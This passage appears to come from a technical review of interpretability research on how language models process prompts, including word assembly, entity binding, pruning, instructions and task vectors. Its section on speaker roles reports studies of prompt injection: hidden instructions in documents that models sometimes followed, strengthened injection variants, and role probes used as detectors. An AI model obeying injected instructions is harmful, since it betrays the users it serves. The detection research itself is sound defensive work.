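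The effect was limited to a few layers. Replacing all the example tokens gave 15% at layer 4, 60% at layer 10 and 10% at layer 16. The effect also required replacing nearly all the output tokens. Averaged over three pairs of tasks, replacing all of them (about 19) gave 90%, while replacing ten gave 10% and replacing seven gave 1%.

The 96% also comes from one favourable pair. Cheng and Zhang report an average of 16.7% over all 56 ordered pairs, but the values in their table average about 12%. Only seven pairs reached 50%, all among four simple tasks. Cheng and Zhang propose that the examples encode a template for the output's format, not the task itself. As evidence, they report no transfer between writing a word in capitals and doing the same with a full stop added. But changing the labels of a sentiment task from "positive" and "negative" to "good" and "bad" made little difference, so the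 template can't consist of particular words.

The most natural explanation for the failure at single positions is redundancy. Each of the five examples demonstrates the task, and later tokens can read it from any of them. If an analyst changes one example, the others still indicate the original task. Similarly, deleting either mention of "river" alone had no effect. Cheng and Zhang describe the encoding as having low redundancy, because a transfer needs almost every position, but their own controls suggest the opposite. Adding strong noise at the last example token, at any layer, did not reduce accuracy, so the model did not need that token's original activation.

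The study is therefore weaker evidence against probes than its main contrast suggests, because the probe found information that the model does use, but reads from many places. The probe's perfect score is also less impressive given that it was already 75% accurate after the first layer, probably because a word in capitals, a digit or "positive" nearly identifies the task.

The tests also left out the last prompt token, the most promising position. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), Hendel, Geva and Globerson transferred tasks by replacing one activation there, after the model had gathered information from the examples. Cheng and Zhang did find that noise at the first token of the new word cut accuracy by 53% to 100% in layers 0 to 14, but that noise may have destroyed the word the model had to transform.

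There is little evidence from other models. Cheng and Zhang repeated the many-position replacement in three other models, using the same pair of tasks and ten test inputs per model. The transfer rate was 90% in Qwen2.5 1.5B, 60% in Llama 3.2 1B and 40% in Gemma 2 2B. The best layer was always at about 30% of the depth. With ten inputs, an observed rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 69%. They report no layer-by-layer test of single positions in these models, so the 0% result comes from Llama 3.2 3B alone. None of the four models has more than about three billion parameters.

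The result also does not apply to everything a prompt can contain. In Dunefsky and colleagues' sentence-length experiment, replacing the activation at "-word" alone was enough. Their prompt stated the length once, whereas Cheng and Zhang's examples repeated the task five times. Before concluding that a model does not use an activation, an analyst should look for other places in the prompt that could supply the same information and patch them all at once.

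## How meaning builds up across the tokens of a text

Information from a word tends to move to later tokens as it passes up through the layers. The pieces of a split word combine in the first few layers, and facts about a named person or thing collect at the last token of the name soon after. The model then uses these combined vectors at later tokens to compute who did what. In the last third of the network, skipping the computation at most prompt tokens does little harm to the reply.

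### From word pieces to words

If a tokeniser splits "cats" into "ca" and "ts", no entry in the embedding table stands for the whole word, so the model has to assemble it from the pieces. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues tested this in *From Tokens to Words* (2024) by artificially splitting ordinary words in Llama 2 7B's input. At each layer, they found the embedding table entry closest to the activation at the last piece. By layer 15, this was the original word more than 80% of the time. When they introduced typos instead, the closest entry was the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time.

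Words that are always split have no table entry to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last piece's activation into a new prompt, in place of a word that the model was asked to repeat. The model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases when the activation came from layers 5 to 7. For 22.6% of the words, it never did so with an activation from any layer. The model may be able to process some of these words in context but not spell them out from a single activation.

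Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out how the pieces of a split word combine. They measured success by the cosine similarity, near the top of the network, between the last piece's activation and the activation of the same word as a single token. In Llama 2 7B, the similarity was 0.91 for "po" + "or" and "poor", but only 0.48 for "err" + "or" and "error". The second piece is the same in both, so the difference must come through attention. Copying the second layer's attention output at "or" from successful runs into failed ones closed 53% of the gap on average. The same swap between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only 6%.

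The next experiment used pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Swapping the attention output now closed 1% of the gap, and swapping the MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings a signal that identifies the first piece, and the MLP block combines it with the second. Longer words need more layers because the middle pieces pass information along. Both steps appeared in all twelve models tested. The steps took one to five layers in models with rotary position encodings, which give attention direct access to the distance between tokens, and five to ten layers in models that learn a separate vector for each position.

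The model sometimes fails to join the tokens of a split word. After "advance" + "d", for example, it predicts continuations such as "raft", as if "d" had started a new word. A probe on the activation after the third layer separated the most successful fifth of splits from the least successful with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. But the method needs a single-token version of every word for comparison, so it leaves out the rare words and technical terms for which joining matters most.

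Joining also makes the pieces harder for simple probes to find. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on two Llama models to identify nearby tokens from one activation. At the last token of a long word or a name, accuracy fell sharply in the early layers for the preceding tokens and for the token itself. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", the traces of "Star" and "Wars" may fade as a representation of the film series replaces them. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the vector still determines both tokens, so "erasure" here means that a linear probe can no longer find them.

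Feucht and colleagues also used the fading to list the expressions that a model treats as units. On Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences they recovered from Llama 2 7B were multi-token words or names, compared with only about 5% of those from Llama 3 8B. Some of the other sequences were plausible units, such as "gold medalists", but fading alone is probably not a reliable sign that a model has formed a unit.

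### Names and the facts attached to them

Facts about an entity collect at the end of its name because the causal mask prevents each token from attending to later ones. At "Space", the text could continue with "Station", "Jam" or "Needle", so the model cannot usefully retrieve facts about Seattle yet. Geva and colleagues (2023) described a stage of subject enrichment, in which early layers gather information about an entity at the last token of its name. Feucht and colleagues note that a model may start at an earlier token when the beginning of a name is distinctive, as "The Eiff" is for the Eiffel Tower.

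Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested how much of a name can be recovered from its last token. They gave a model one activation from that token, along with a trained vector that prompts the model to write out the name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. As a control, they tested Phi-2 on random three-token sequences from the same texts, and it reproduced only 9% of them.

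This gap suggests that models handle names differently from arbitrary strings, though names are also easier to guess from their last token. How often a name occurred in training text mattered more than its number of tokens, which fits both explanations. When Phi-2 could also attend to the original text, exact matches rose from 64% to 93%. The last token therefore does not usually need to hold the full name, because later tokens can copy the spelling from the earlier pieces. Replacing only the last token's activation leaves those earlier pieces available.

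### Binding attributes to entities

A prompt with two people and two countries poses a further problem, because the model has to keep track of which belongs to whom. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied texts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds a label to each vector, and that a person and a country with matching labels belong together:

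```
Alice:   g(Alice)  + e₁        France:    f(France)   + a₁
Bob:     g(Bob)    + e₂        Thailand:  f(Thailand) + a₂
```

Here g and f represent the person and the country, and the labels e and a depend only on which pair the word belongs to. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks up the country whose label matches his.

The difference a₂ − a₁ can be estimated by averaging the activations of the second country over many texts and subtracting the average for the first country. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" exchanges the labels:

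```
France:    f(France)   + a₁ + (a₂ − a₁) = f(France)   + a₂
Thailand:  f(Thailand) + a₂ − (a₂ − a₁) = f(Thailand) + a₁
```

The text still names the same countries in the same order, but the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Feng and Steinhardt made this change in a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters and measured how often it still gave the answer the text supports.

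| Labels exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Both, using random vectors | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The fourth row is the most convincing because exchanging both sets of labels disturbs the model more than exchanging one, yet it restores the correct answers, since the labels match again. Feng and Steinhardt found the effect in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested, although one question-answering task used a different mechanism. They also changed the position encodings so that the two people traded places in the sequence. The answers barely changed, so the label is part of the vector and does not depend on the token's position.

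Longer lists are harder. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguished three signals that could lead a model to the answer. They used pairs of prompts like these:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
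| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the last token's activation from the second prompt into the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer. If the activation encodes "the second clause", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes "whatever goes with Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it holds a pointer to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie". They call these signals positional, lexical and reflexive, respectively.

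All three signals occurred in nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, with 20 clauses, the positional signal determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last clause. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the model depended more on the other two signals. Many of the remaining errors there fell on neighbouring clauses. The pointer mattered most when the answer came first in its clause, as in "Who loves tea?". Because "Tim" comes before "tea", the causal mask prevents "Tim" from receiving information about "tea", so the model cannot find Tim by searching for a name that has "tea" stored with it.

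Gur-Arieh and colleagues then predicted the model's answers with a weighted sum of the three signals. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the sum scored about 0.95, the positional signal alone 0.44, and a uniform guess 0.50. Earlier studies with two or three pairs had found mainly the positional signal, which shows that results from short test prompts can be incomplete. Adding 10,000 tokens of filler between the clauses removed almost all positional information about the first half of the list, except for the first clause. This loss may help explain why models often miss facts in the middle of long prompts.

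### Punctuation and other light words

Tokens such as commas and "the" have little meaning of their own, so their vectors may have more room for information about the surrounding text than a noun's vector, which has to represent the noun. These tokens also come at points where that information is available or needed. A full stop is the first position that can draw on the whole sentence. Almost any noun could follow "the", so the model needs the topic to predict which one.

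Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text can be recovered from each token. They combined the token's activations from all layers into one vector and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the earlier text from it. The score is the reconstruction loss:

```
C(i) = − log P( tokens 1 to i−1 | vector from token i )
```

A lower score means better reconstruction. In OPT, Phi and Llama models, determiners such as "the" and punctuation marks had the lowest scores, and nouns had some of the highest. The score reflects what this decoder can extract, so a noun's vector may still contain the information even if its score is high.

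They also removed light words from test questions. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and BABILong-4k hides facts in up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. These are the accuracies for Llama 3 8B:

| Removed from the prompt | MMLU | BABILong-4k |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| Punctuation | 41.9% | 35.9% |
| Articles | 41.5% | 38.9% |
| All common function words | 36.5% | 33.1% |
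| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to remove | 40.3% | 36.0% |

Razzhigaev and colleagues take the losses as evidence that models store context in these tokens. That is possible, but the test cannot rule out other causes. Removing "in" and "on" can change the meaning of a sentence, and removing any token produces text unlike the training data.

Zeroing activations while leaving the text unchanged is more direct. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then zeroed the activations on full stops and question marks, one layer at a time, to test whether those activations were necessary. To test whether they were sufficient, they kept only those activations and zeroed the rest.

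| Model | Layers where punctuation was both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma | none |

The five layers in GPT-2 are the last five, but this is weak evidence that the model summarises each sentence at its full stop and then works from the summaries. When Chauhan and colleagues tested the marks separately, the question mark produced most of the effect. In their example prompt, the question mark is the last token, where the model gives its answer, and any token in that position would be sufficient in late layers. Full stops alone were necessary only in layers 0 to 4, and they were not sufficient there.

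Full stops seem to carry sentence content for a few layers in two of the models. When the researchers replaced the first full stop's activation with one from another prompt, GPT-2 and DeepSeek answered according to the other prompt's sentence most often when the replacement was at layer 4. In DeepSeek, the rate rose from about 20% to 60% at that layer, then immediately fell back. Replacing the whole first sentence lost most of its effect at about the same depth, which suggests that the sentence's information had moved to later tokens. In Gemma, replacing the full stop's activation had almost no effect.

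The method may explain part of the difference between models. Keeping only punctuation also removes the first token, which often serves as an attention sink, so a model may fail because attention no longer works normally. Sinks can also form at full stops, so heavy attention to a full stop is poor evidence that it stores a summary.

### Preparing for text that has not come yet

A paragraph break has little meaning of its own, but the model must start a new paragraph from it. In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues copied the activation at a double newline from one context into another and found that this transferred significant information about the paragraph that followed in the original context. The result resembles the rhyme at the line break in Claude Opus 4.6. The model may not have planned the paragraph, though. A new paragraph usually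 continues the topic of the last one, so the activation at the newline may only have carried that topic forward.

The same ambiguity appears in the debate between "pre-caching" (features computed only for later use) and "breadcrumbs" (features that serve the next token too). To separate the two, *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* used myopic training, which prevents errors at later positions from influencing what the model learns to compute at earlier ones. In small models like GPT-2, the results suggested much less pre-caching in natural language than in a synthetic task that required it. Pre-caching became more important with scale and was no longer negligible in larger models.

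*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested whether pre-cached features explain how well a model's activations predict the tokens ahead. The study trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions past the next one from Gemma 2's activations, then checked which features the maps used. Features with stronger signs of pre-caching contributed less. The paper calls this strong evidence that the activations predict later tokens through features that also help predict the next one. It is good evidence for the next few words of ordinary text, but the maps would miss a feature that the model stores for an attention head to read several paragraphs later.

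How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed a model's activations on the prompt into discrete codes and measured how much information they carried about each future token. On text generated from a formal grammar, the codes were informative mainly about the first few tokens. On path-finding problems, where the first step can depend on the destination, they were informative about tokens much further ahead. The models were trained for these tasks, so the result shows what a transformer can learn to do, and large general models may prepare less.

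### How story length changes the movement of information

Researchers can use family puzzles to study how a model combines separate facts. One short puzzle begins "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth." The model must then complete a sentence about Elizabeth's relation to Michael with the single word "daughter". In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) varied the number of relations that the model had to combine. They replaced one relation word with another, such as "brother" with "father", and patched the original activation back in at each layer and position.

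Patching at the relation word works only while its information has not yet reached later tokens, or while the information still moves directly from that word to the last token. In most of the pretrained models tested, the effect of patching faded at earlier layers in longer stories, especially for relations in the middle, so the information left the word sooner. In stories with only brothers and sisters, the information also began to reach the last token sooner. This earlier arrival did not appear in a separate set of stories with more varied relations, so it may not be general.

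Curth and colleagues regard the pattern as limited evidence that models use more of their layers to combine information when a problem is harder. Story length could explain some of the pattern, because longer stories have more tokens that can receive a copy of the relation in early layers. The patching tests also used at most 30 stories per setting, and they included stories the model originally answered wrongly, as long as changing the relation changed its answer.

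The clearest change came from fine-tuning GPT-2 and Pythia models on the puzzles. The models started to combine relations at intermediate family words, before the final sentence revealed which two people the puzzle asked about, so they were clearly computing something for later use. Adding a brother to a chain often leaves the answer unchanged, while adding a father changes it, and the fine-tuned models passed on much more information about fathers and uncles than about brothers. Replacing a single "uncle" activation with "brother" had little effect because the uncle's influence had already spread to other tokens, but the reverse replacement worked much better.

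### Recovering from damaged input

Models often give the right answer even when a prompt has missing or misspelled words. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied this in small attention-only transformers trained only on undamaged number sequences, and in five language models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model on a damaged prompt and replaced its activations with those from the clean version, one position at a time.

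In the ten-layer number model, replacing a damaged position in the first layer had about 20 times as much effect as replacing an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, replacing undamaged positions had more effect, and near the top almost all the effect came from replacing the last token. The language models showed the same progression at different depths. Garg and Beck describe this as a two-phase process of repair.

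Any patching experiment would produce the two ends of this pattern, even if the model repaired nothing, because the prompts initially differ only at the damaged positions and the answer depends only on the last token in the final layer. The informative results are the depth at which the effect moves and the finding that no small group of heads is essential. Disabling up to all eight heads in one layer of the number model left average accuracy close to normal.

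To study recovery further, they compared successes and failures. They moved the last token's activation in steps from its clean value to its damaged value, and compared the change in the answer's logit with a straight-line prediction from the gradient. The prediction was accurate for both groups over small steps. Over the full distance, its error at the final layer of the language models was roughly six to eight times as large for failures as for successes, so failed prompts end up where the model's response is much less predictable.

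A probe on the damaged prompt's activation after the first layer predicted failure with a mean AUROC of 0.78. Checking the 10% of prompts with the highest predicted risk would catch 2.6 times as many failures as checking 10% at random. The probe could be useful because it works before the model generates anything. But a first-layer activation contains little beyond a mixture of the prompt's words, so a classifier that uses only the text might do as well.

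### How much depth prompt tokens need

Engineers who want to speed up prefill have tested directly which computations on the prompt a model can do without. He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *POP*, short for prefill-only pruning, multiplied the output of each layer's blocks by a gate g. The layer works normally at g = 1 and adds nothing at g = 0:

```
m(l) = h(l−1) + g × Attention
h(l) = m(l)   + g × MLP

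loss(g=0) − loss(g=1)  ≈  − ∂loss/∂g + ½ ∂²loss/∂g²
importance             =  average of (∂loss/∂g)²
```

The second-order estimate in the third line takes a lot of computation. But when the model samples the replies itself, the first derivative averages to zero and the average second derivative equals the average squared first derivative, so one backward pass per example is enough. The factor of ½ does not affect the ranking of layers.

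He and colleagues used separate gates for prefill and decode. They found that the final layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-VL 8B were extremely important for generated tokens but hardly mattered for prompt tokens. They then skipped roughly the last third of the layers during prefill, whereas ShortGPT, an earlier method, removes layers from both stages. The last prompt token still went through every layer, because the model uses it to predict the first token of the reply.

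| Accuracy (%) | Llama, all layers | Llama, ShortGPT | Llama, POP | Qwen, all layers | Qwen, POP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.3 | 65.8 | 67.4 | 75.0 | 75.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 79.7 | 0.4 | 77.3 | 81.5 | 80.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 68.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 | 92.1 | 89.6 |
| HotpotQA (questions on long texts) | 55.7 | 3.8 | 53.5 | 65.5 | 63.1 |
| Average of all tests | 70.2 | 34.9 | 68.5 | 74.0 | 73.2 |

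Part of this result follows from the architecture. The top layer's output at a prompt token other than the last cannot affect the reply, so its importance there must be zero. The layer below can affect the reply only through one remaining attention block, the one below that through two, and so on. The measurements also show that the contribution is still small ten layers from the top, though not zero, since Llama lost two to four points on mathematics and programming.

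POP computes keys and values for every layer that a prompt token skips, using the vector from the last layer the token went through (layer 22 of 32 in Llama). A generated token at layer 30 can therefore still attend to the whole prompt, but only through keys and values computed from the layer 22 state. The experiment shows that further processing of that state is mostly unnecessary for these tests. A probe might still find information in the normal layer 30 activations, and skipping layers might harm rarer behaviours more than it harms average accuracy.

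Another way to save computation is to drop whole tokens partway up the network. In *FastKV*, Jo, Song and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B an input of 128,000 tokens and listed the 512 tokens that received the most attention at each layer. The lists changed quickly from layer to layer until about layer 15, then became much more stable. They therefore processed every token up to layer 15 and passed to the layers above only the 20% or so that received the most attention from the last few tokens of the prompt.

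FastKV also discards most of the KV cache, so its total accuracy loss overstates the loss from dropping tokens. SnapKV shrinks the cache but processes every token at every layer, so comparing the two methods helps separate these effects. On the LongBench tests, with 20% of the cache, SnapKV averaged about 49.4 and FastKV about 49.0, compared with about 50.1 for the full model. On RULER, a harder set of long-context tests, with 10% of the cache, SnapKV scored 73.6 and FastKV 75.6, compared with 86.0 for the full model. Most of the loss therefore came from shrinking the cache, and dropping tokens above layer 15 caused little or no loss.

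GemFilter, a third method in the comparison, also selects tokens at a middle layer, but then starts again with only those tokens as the prompt. It scored 42.3 on LongBench, compared with 49.0 for FastKV with the same share of the cache. The methods differ in other details, but the gap most likely arises because FastKV's surviving activations already contained information from the tokens it later dropped. A token that seems unimportant in the upper layers may therefore have already contributed to other tokens' activations in the lower layers.

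*TokenGate*, by Patel, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), replaces the attention rule with a small network that learns which tokens to keep. It cut the wait for the first token by a factor of 1.4 to 11.3 without losing accuracy. In one example, the model correctly answered where a film director was born after passing only 256 of about 5,000 tokens to the upper layers. But Patel and colleagues fine-tuned the model together with the selector, so the model could learn to move the information it needed into the kept tokens before the others were dropped. Their results show how few tokens the upper layers can work with after such training, while FastKV is better evidence about an unmodified model.

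## How instructions, speaker roles and examples change the processing of a text

The sentence "The patients care for Adam." can appear in a prompt after a request to check its grammar, inside a web page that a tool returned, or after several examples of a task. An analyst can ask whether such a context changes how the model represents the sentence, or only how the model uses it afterwards.

### Instructions

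Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, tested this with five tasks that require a "yes" or "no":

- Is a sentence grammatical?
- Does it contain a stereotype?
- Is its reasoning coherent?
- Does it fit what people know about the world? (If Ali is 35 years older than Wei, Ali can't be Wei's child.)
- Does the last sentence of a story correctly state, for example, where a banana is after someone has moved it?

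They gave these tasks to Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with seven to eight billion parameters in three arrangements: the instruction before the text, the text before the instruction, and four labelled examples with no instruction. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens of the judged text and trained a linear probe to predict the correct answer. They did the same for the output tokens.

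| | Judged text | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Largest spread in probe accuracy across arrangements | ±0.7 points | ±2.2 points |
| Rank correlation with the accuracy of the model's answers | −0.15 | 0.62 |
| Loss in probe accuracy when the instruction was about something else | 2 points | 10 points |
| Increase from the smallest to the largest Qwen 2.5 model | 30% | 46% |
| Increase from the smallest to the largest OLMo 2 model | 20% | 30% |

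Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, also had little effect on how the model processed the judged text but a clear effect on how it processed the output tokens. Waldis and colleagues conclude that instructions mainly determine how a model produces its answer and leave its processing of the text largely unchanged.

The evidence on how instructions and examples change the processing of a text is uneven. When the text comes before the instruction, the causal mask prevents the instruction from affecting the text's activations, so finding them unchanged is uninformative. This order is useful as a no-instruction baseline. Putting an instruction or four examples before the text hardly changed probe accuracy relative to that baseline.

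An instruction could still change every activation a lot without changing how well a weighted sum separates good texts from bad ones. Averaging could also hide a change at a single token. For example, the correct and incorrect versions of the banana story differ only in their last few words. If an instruction made the model check the claim at the final full stop, the average would mix that one activation with dozens of others.

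The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The output is the model's own "yes" or "no", and an activation on a generated "yes" includes the embedding of "yes". A probe there can detect the answer directly, so its accuracy should follow the accuracy of the answers. Consistent with this, the output probe agreed with the model's answers most often in the earliest layers. On the judged text, probe accuracy barely varied between arrangements, which limits what a correlation can show. The figure of −0.15 also pools all tasks and models. Within single tasks, the correlation across items was positive, from 0.15 for the stories to 0.37 for grammar.

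Waldis and colleagues obtained better evidence by blocking attention. They put the instruction first and prevented the judged text from attending to it, but let the output tokens do so. Answer accuracy fell by 4.0 points and probe accuracy on the text by 0.8. On average, then, the models answered nearly as accurately when they had processed the text without access to the instruction. But the effect varied by task, with accuracy falling by 13 points on grammar, rising by 6 on the stories and barely changing on the coherence and world-knowledge tasks. For grammar, the instruction probably changes how the models process the text in a way that affects their answers.

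When Waldis and colleagues stopped all later tokens from attending to the instruction, answer accuracy fell by 58.0 points, while probe accuracy fell by only 0.8 points on the text and 3.0 on the output. Much of the 58-point drop has little to do with the judgement itself, because the instruction also specifies a "yes" or "no" answer. Accuracy with the instruction first was about 66%, so the drop leaves about 8%, far below the 50% that random yes/no answers would get. Most replies were probably in the wrong form. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate this effect from a loss of information about the task.

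The tasks are also short and have two possible answers. Moving the instruction changed accuracy by about three points here, while Ok and Lee found a gap of almost 15 points between orders on multiple-choice questions about a text. The results suggest that, for simple judgements, a model encodes much of what it needs before the question appears. An analyst who wants to know which task the model is doing should record activations on the tokens after the text as well as on the text itself.

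### Speaker roles

The role tags in a chat template mark whether text comes from the system, the user, the assistant, a tool or the model's own reasoning. A probe trained on ordinary conversations to recognise these roles could succeed without detecting the tags, because users ask questions and reasoning text sounds like analysis.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, removed this confound by building role probes as follows:

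1. Take passages of ordinary web text that contain no instructions or dialogue.
2. Make five copies of each passage and put each copy inside a different role tag.
3. Record the activations on the passage's tokens and train a linear probe at each layer to predict the tag.

The words are the same in all five copies, so the probe can only learn how the tag changes the activations. For each token, the probe gives a probability for every role.

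Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to real dialogue. In a conversation about gardening, the probe for gpt-oss-20b assigned the "reasoning" role an average probability of 85% on the model's reasoning, 3% on user text and 5% on the assistant's answers. When the researchers removed all the tags, the probability on the reasoning text was still 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, it was 85%, and the probability of "user" for that text was 2%.

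They repeated the test in four models with user messages from 200 real conversations. When the messages were inside tool tags, the probe still gave "user" a probability of 76% to 88% and "tool" never more than 20%. In these tests, the style of a text affected the probe far more than its tag did.

This can happen with a probe that learned only from tags. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a user tag moves an activation by +1 along some direction and a tool tag moves it by −1. A probe trained on neutral text learns to separate the two at zero. If the style of a typical user message adds +4 along the same direction, a user-style message scores +5 inside user tags and +3 inside tool tags. The probe labels both as user text, although the tag still changes the score by 2.

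The real results also show a small effect of the tag. When the tag changed, the probability of "tool" rose from between 0% and about 5% to between 9% and 20%. These measurements support the claim that style and tags move activations along overlapping directions, and that style moves them further. They don't establish Ye and colleagues' broader conclusion that role boundaries dissolve inside the model, because the tag may also be easy to detect along another direction, and later tokens can still attend to the tag itself. A probe trained on every combination of style and tag would show whether the model represents the two separately.

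The probability of "system" also depended on a token's position. It fell steadily further into the prompt, and inserting system tags there did not raise it. This may be because system text normally comes first.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (October 2026) reassessed role probes as one of five ways to detect instructions hidden in documents that a model processes. They compared 2,000 prompts containing such instructions with 1,000 harmless prompts in the same template. The probe's score was the average probability of "system" over up to 16 tokens of the document.

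| AUROC of the role probe | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden instructions | 0.707 | 0.770 |
| Instructions the model followed | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Instructions the model did not follow | 0.631 | 0.757 |

These scores are well above chance but too low for a reliable detector. They don't contradict the results of Ye and colleagues, who measured the probabilities of "user" and "reasoning" rather than "system". Gupta and Tembey also placed the documents in the user's message instead of a tool result. The scores changed from Gupta and Tembey's earlier results, but the exact settings of the earlier probe are no longer available, so the change can't be attributed to the matched template alone.

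In both models, the role probe picked out instructions more clearly when the model followed them than when it didn't. A probe trained to detect hidden instructions at the last prompt token showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.637 for instructions that the Qwen model followed and 0.898 for those it didn't. This suggests that the role score is closer to measuring an instruction's influence than its presence. However, 234 of the 569 instructions that Gemma followed were variants that the researchers had strengthened and kept because they worked, so the instructions it followed may also differ in wording from those it didn't.

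### Examples and task vectors

Examples can specify a task without any instruction. After "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model continues with "Yellow", and researchers call this in-context learning. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether the model compresses the examples into a single activation:

1. Run the examples with an irrelevant last item, such as "Plum →", and save the activation at the final arrow at a middle layer.
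2. Run "Corn →" alone.
3. Overwrite the activation at its arrow with the saved one, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

Across 18 simple tasks, inserting the saved vector in place of the examples preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models reached with the examples in the prompt. Without the examples or the vector, they reached only 10% to 20%. The vector could also override examples of a different task. When the prompt showed how to put verbs into the past tense and Hendel and colleagues inserted the vector for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

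The arrow is the last prompt token, the position that Cheng and Zhang left out when they replaced single activations.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task information to a few attention heads. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for a task. Then they ran prompts with the example answers shuffled, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer:

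```
effect(head) = P(correct | shuffled examples, head's output replaced)
             − P(correct | shuffled examples)

function vector for a task = sum of the average outputs of the
                             heads with the largest effects
```

In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the vector came from only ten attention heads. Adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average of the whole activation instead raised it only to 9.5%, so most of the gain depended on selecting the heads. These figures count only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples.

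The selected heads mostly attended to the answers in the examples, and Cheng and Zhang likewise had to replace the answers to transfer a task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples before it. According to *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026), later research has confirmed that these heads are important and found that the relevant heads vary with the task. Newer methods vary the added vector with the input, because one fixed vector doesn't suit every case.

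An instruction and a set of examples can specify the same task, but models seem to represent the two differently. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with no instruction or examples. The 20 most important attention heads for instructions and the 20 most important for examples had only four in common in Llama 3.1 8B and seven in Llama 3.2 3B.

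Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share about 0.4 heads on average. The overlap is therefore greater than chance but small, and a monitor that identifies tasks from the heads used for examples could miss the same task when a user states it in words. Davidson and colleagues also found that adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from making a larger change to the activations.

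Function vectors also suggest a mechanism for Waldis and colleagues' main result. Attention heads that carry information about the task to the last token can change the answer without changing any activation on the text's tokens.

### Words that take on new neighbours

Long runs of examples can also change the activations on the words themselves. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk over the grid, in which each word was a neighbour of the one before, but never described the grid in the prompt. For each word, they averaged the activations from its recent occurrences and plotted the averages along their first two principal components. After enough steps, the plot looked like the grid.

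They measured the change with the Dirichlet energy, which is low when words that are neighbours on the grid have similar activations:

```
E = sum over neighbouring words i, j of  | h(i) − h(j) |²
```

Suppose that "apple", "car" and "bird" lie in a row and each activation is a single number. If the numbers are 0, 5 and 1, the energy is 25 + 16 = 41. If they change to 0, 1 and 2, the energy falls to 1 + 1 = 2. Shrinking all activations would also lower the energy, so some studies divide it by the same sum over all pairs of words. Here the ratio falls from 41/42 to 2/6.

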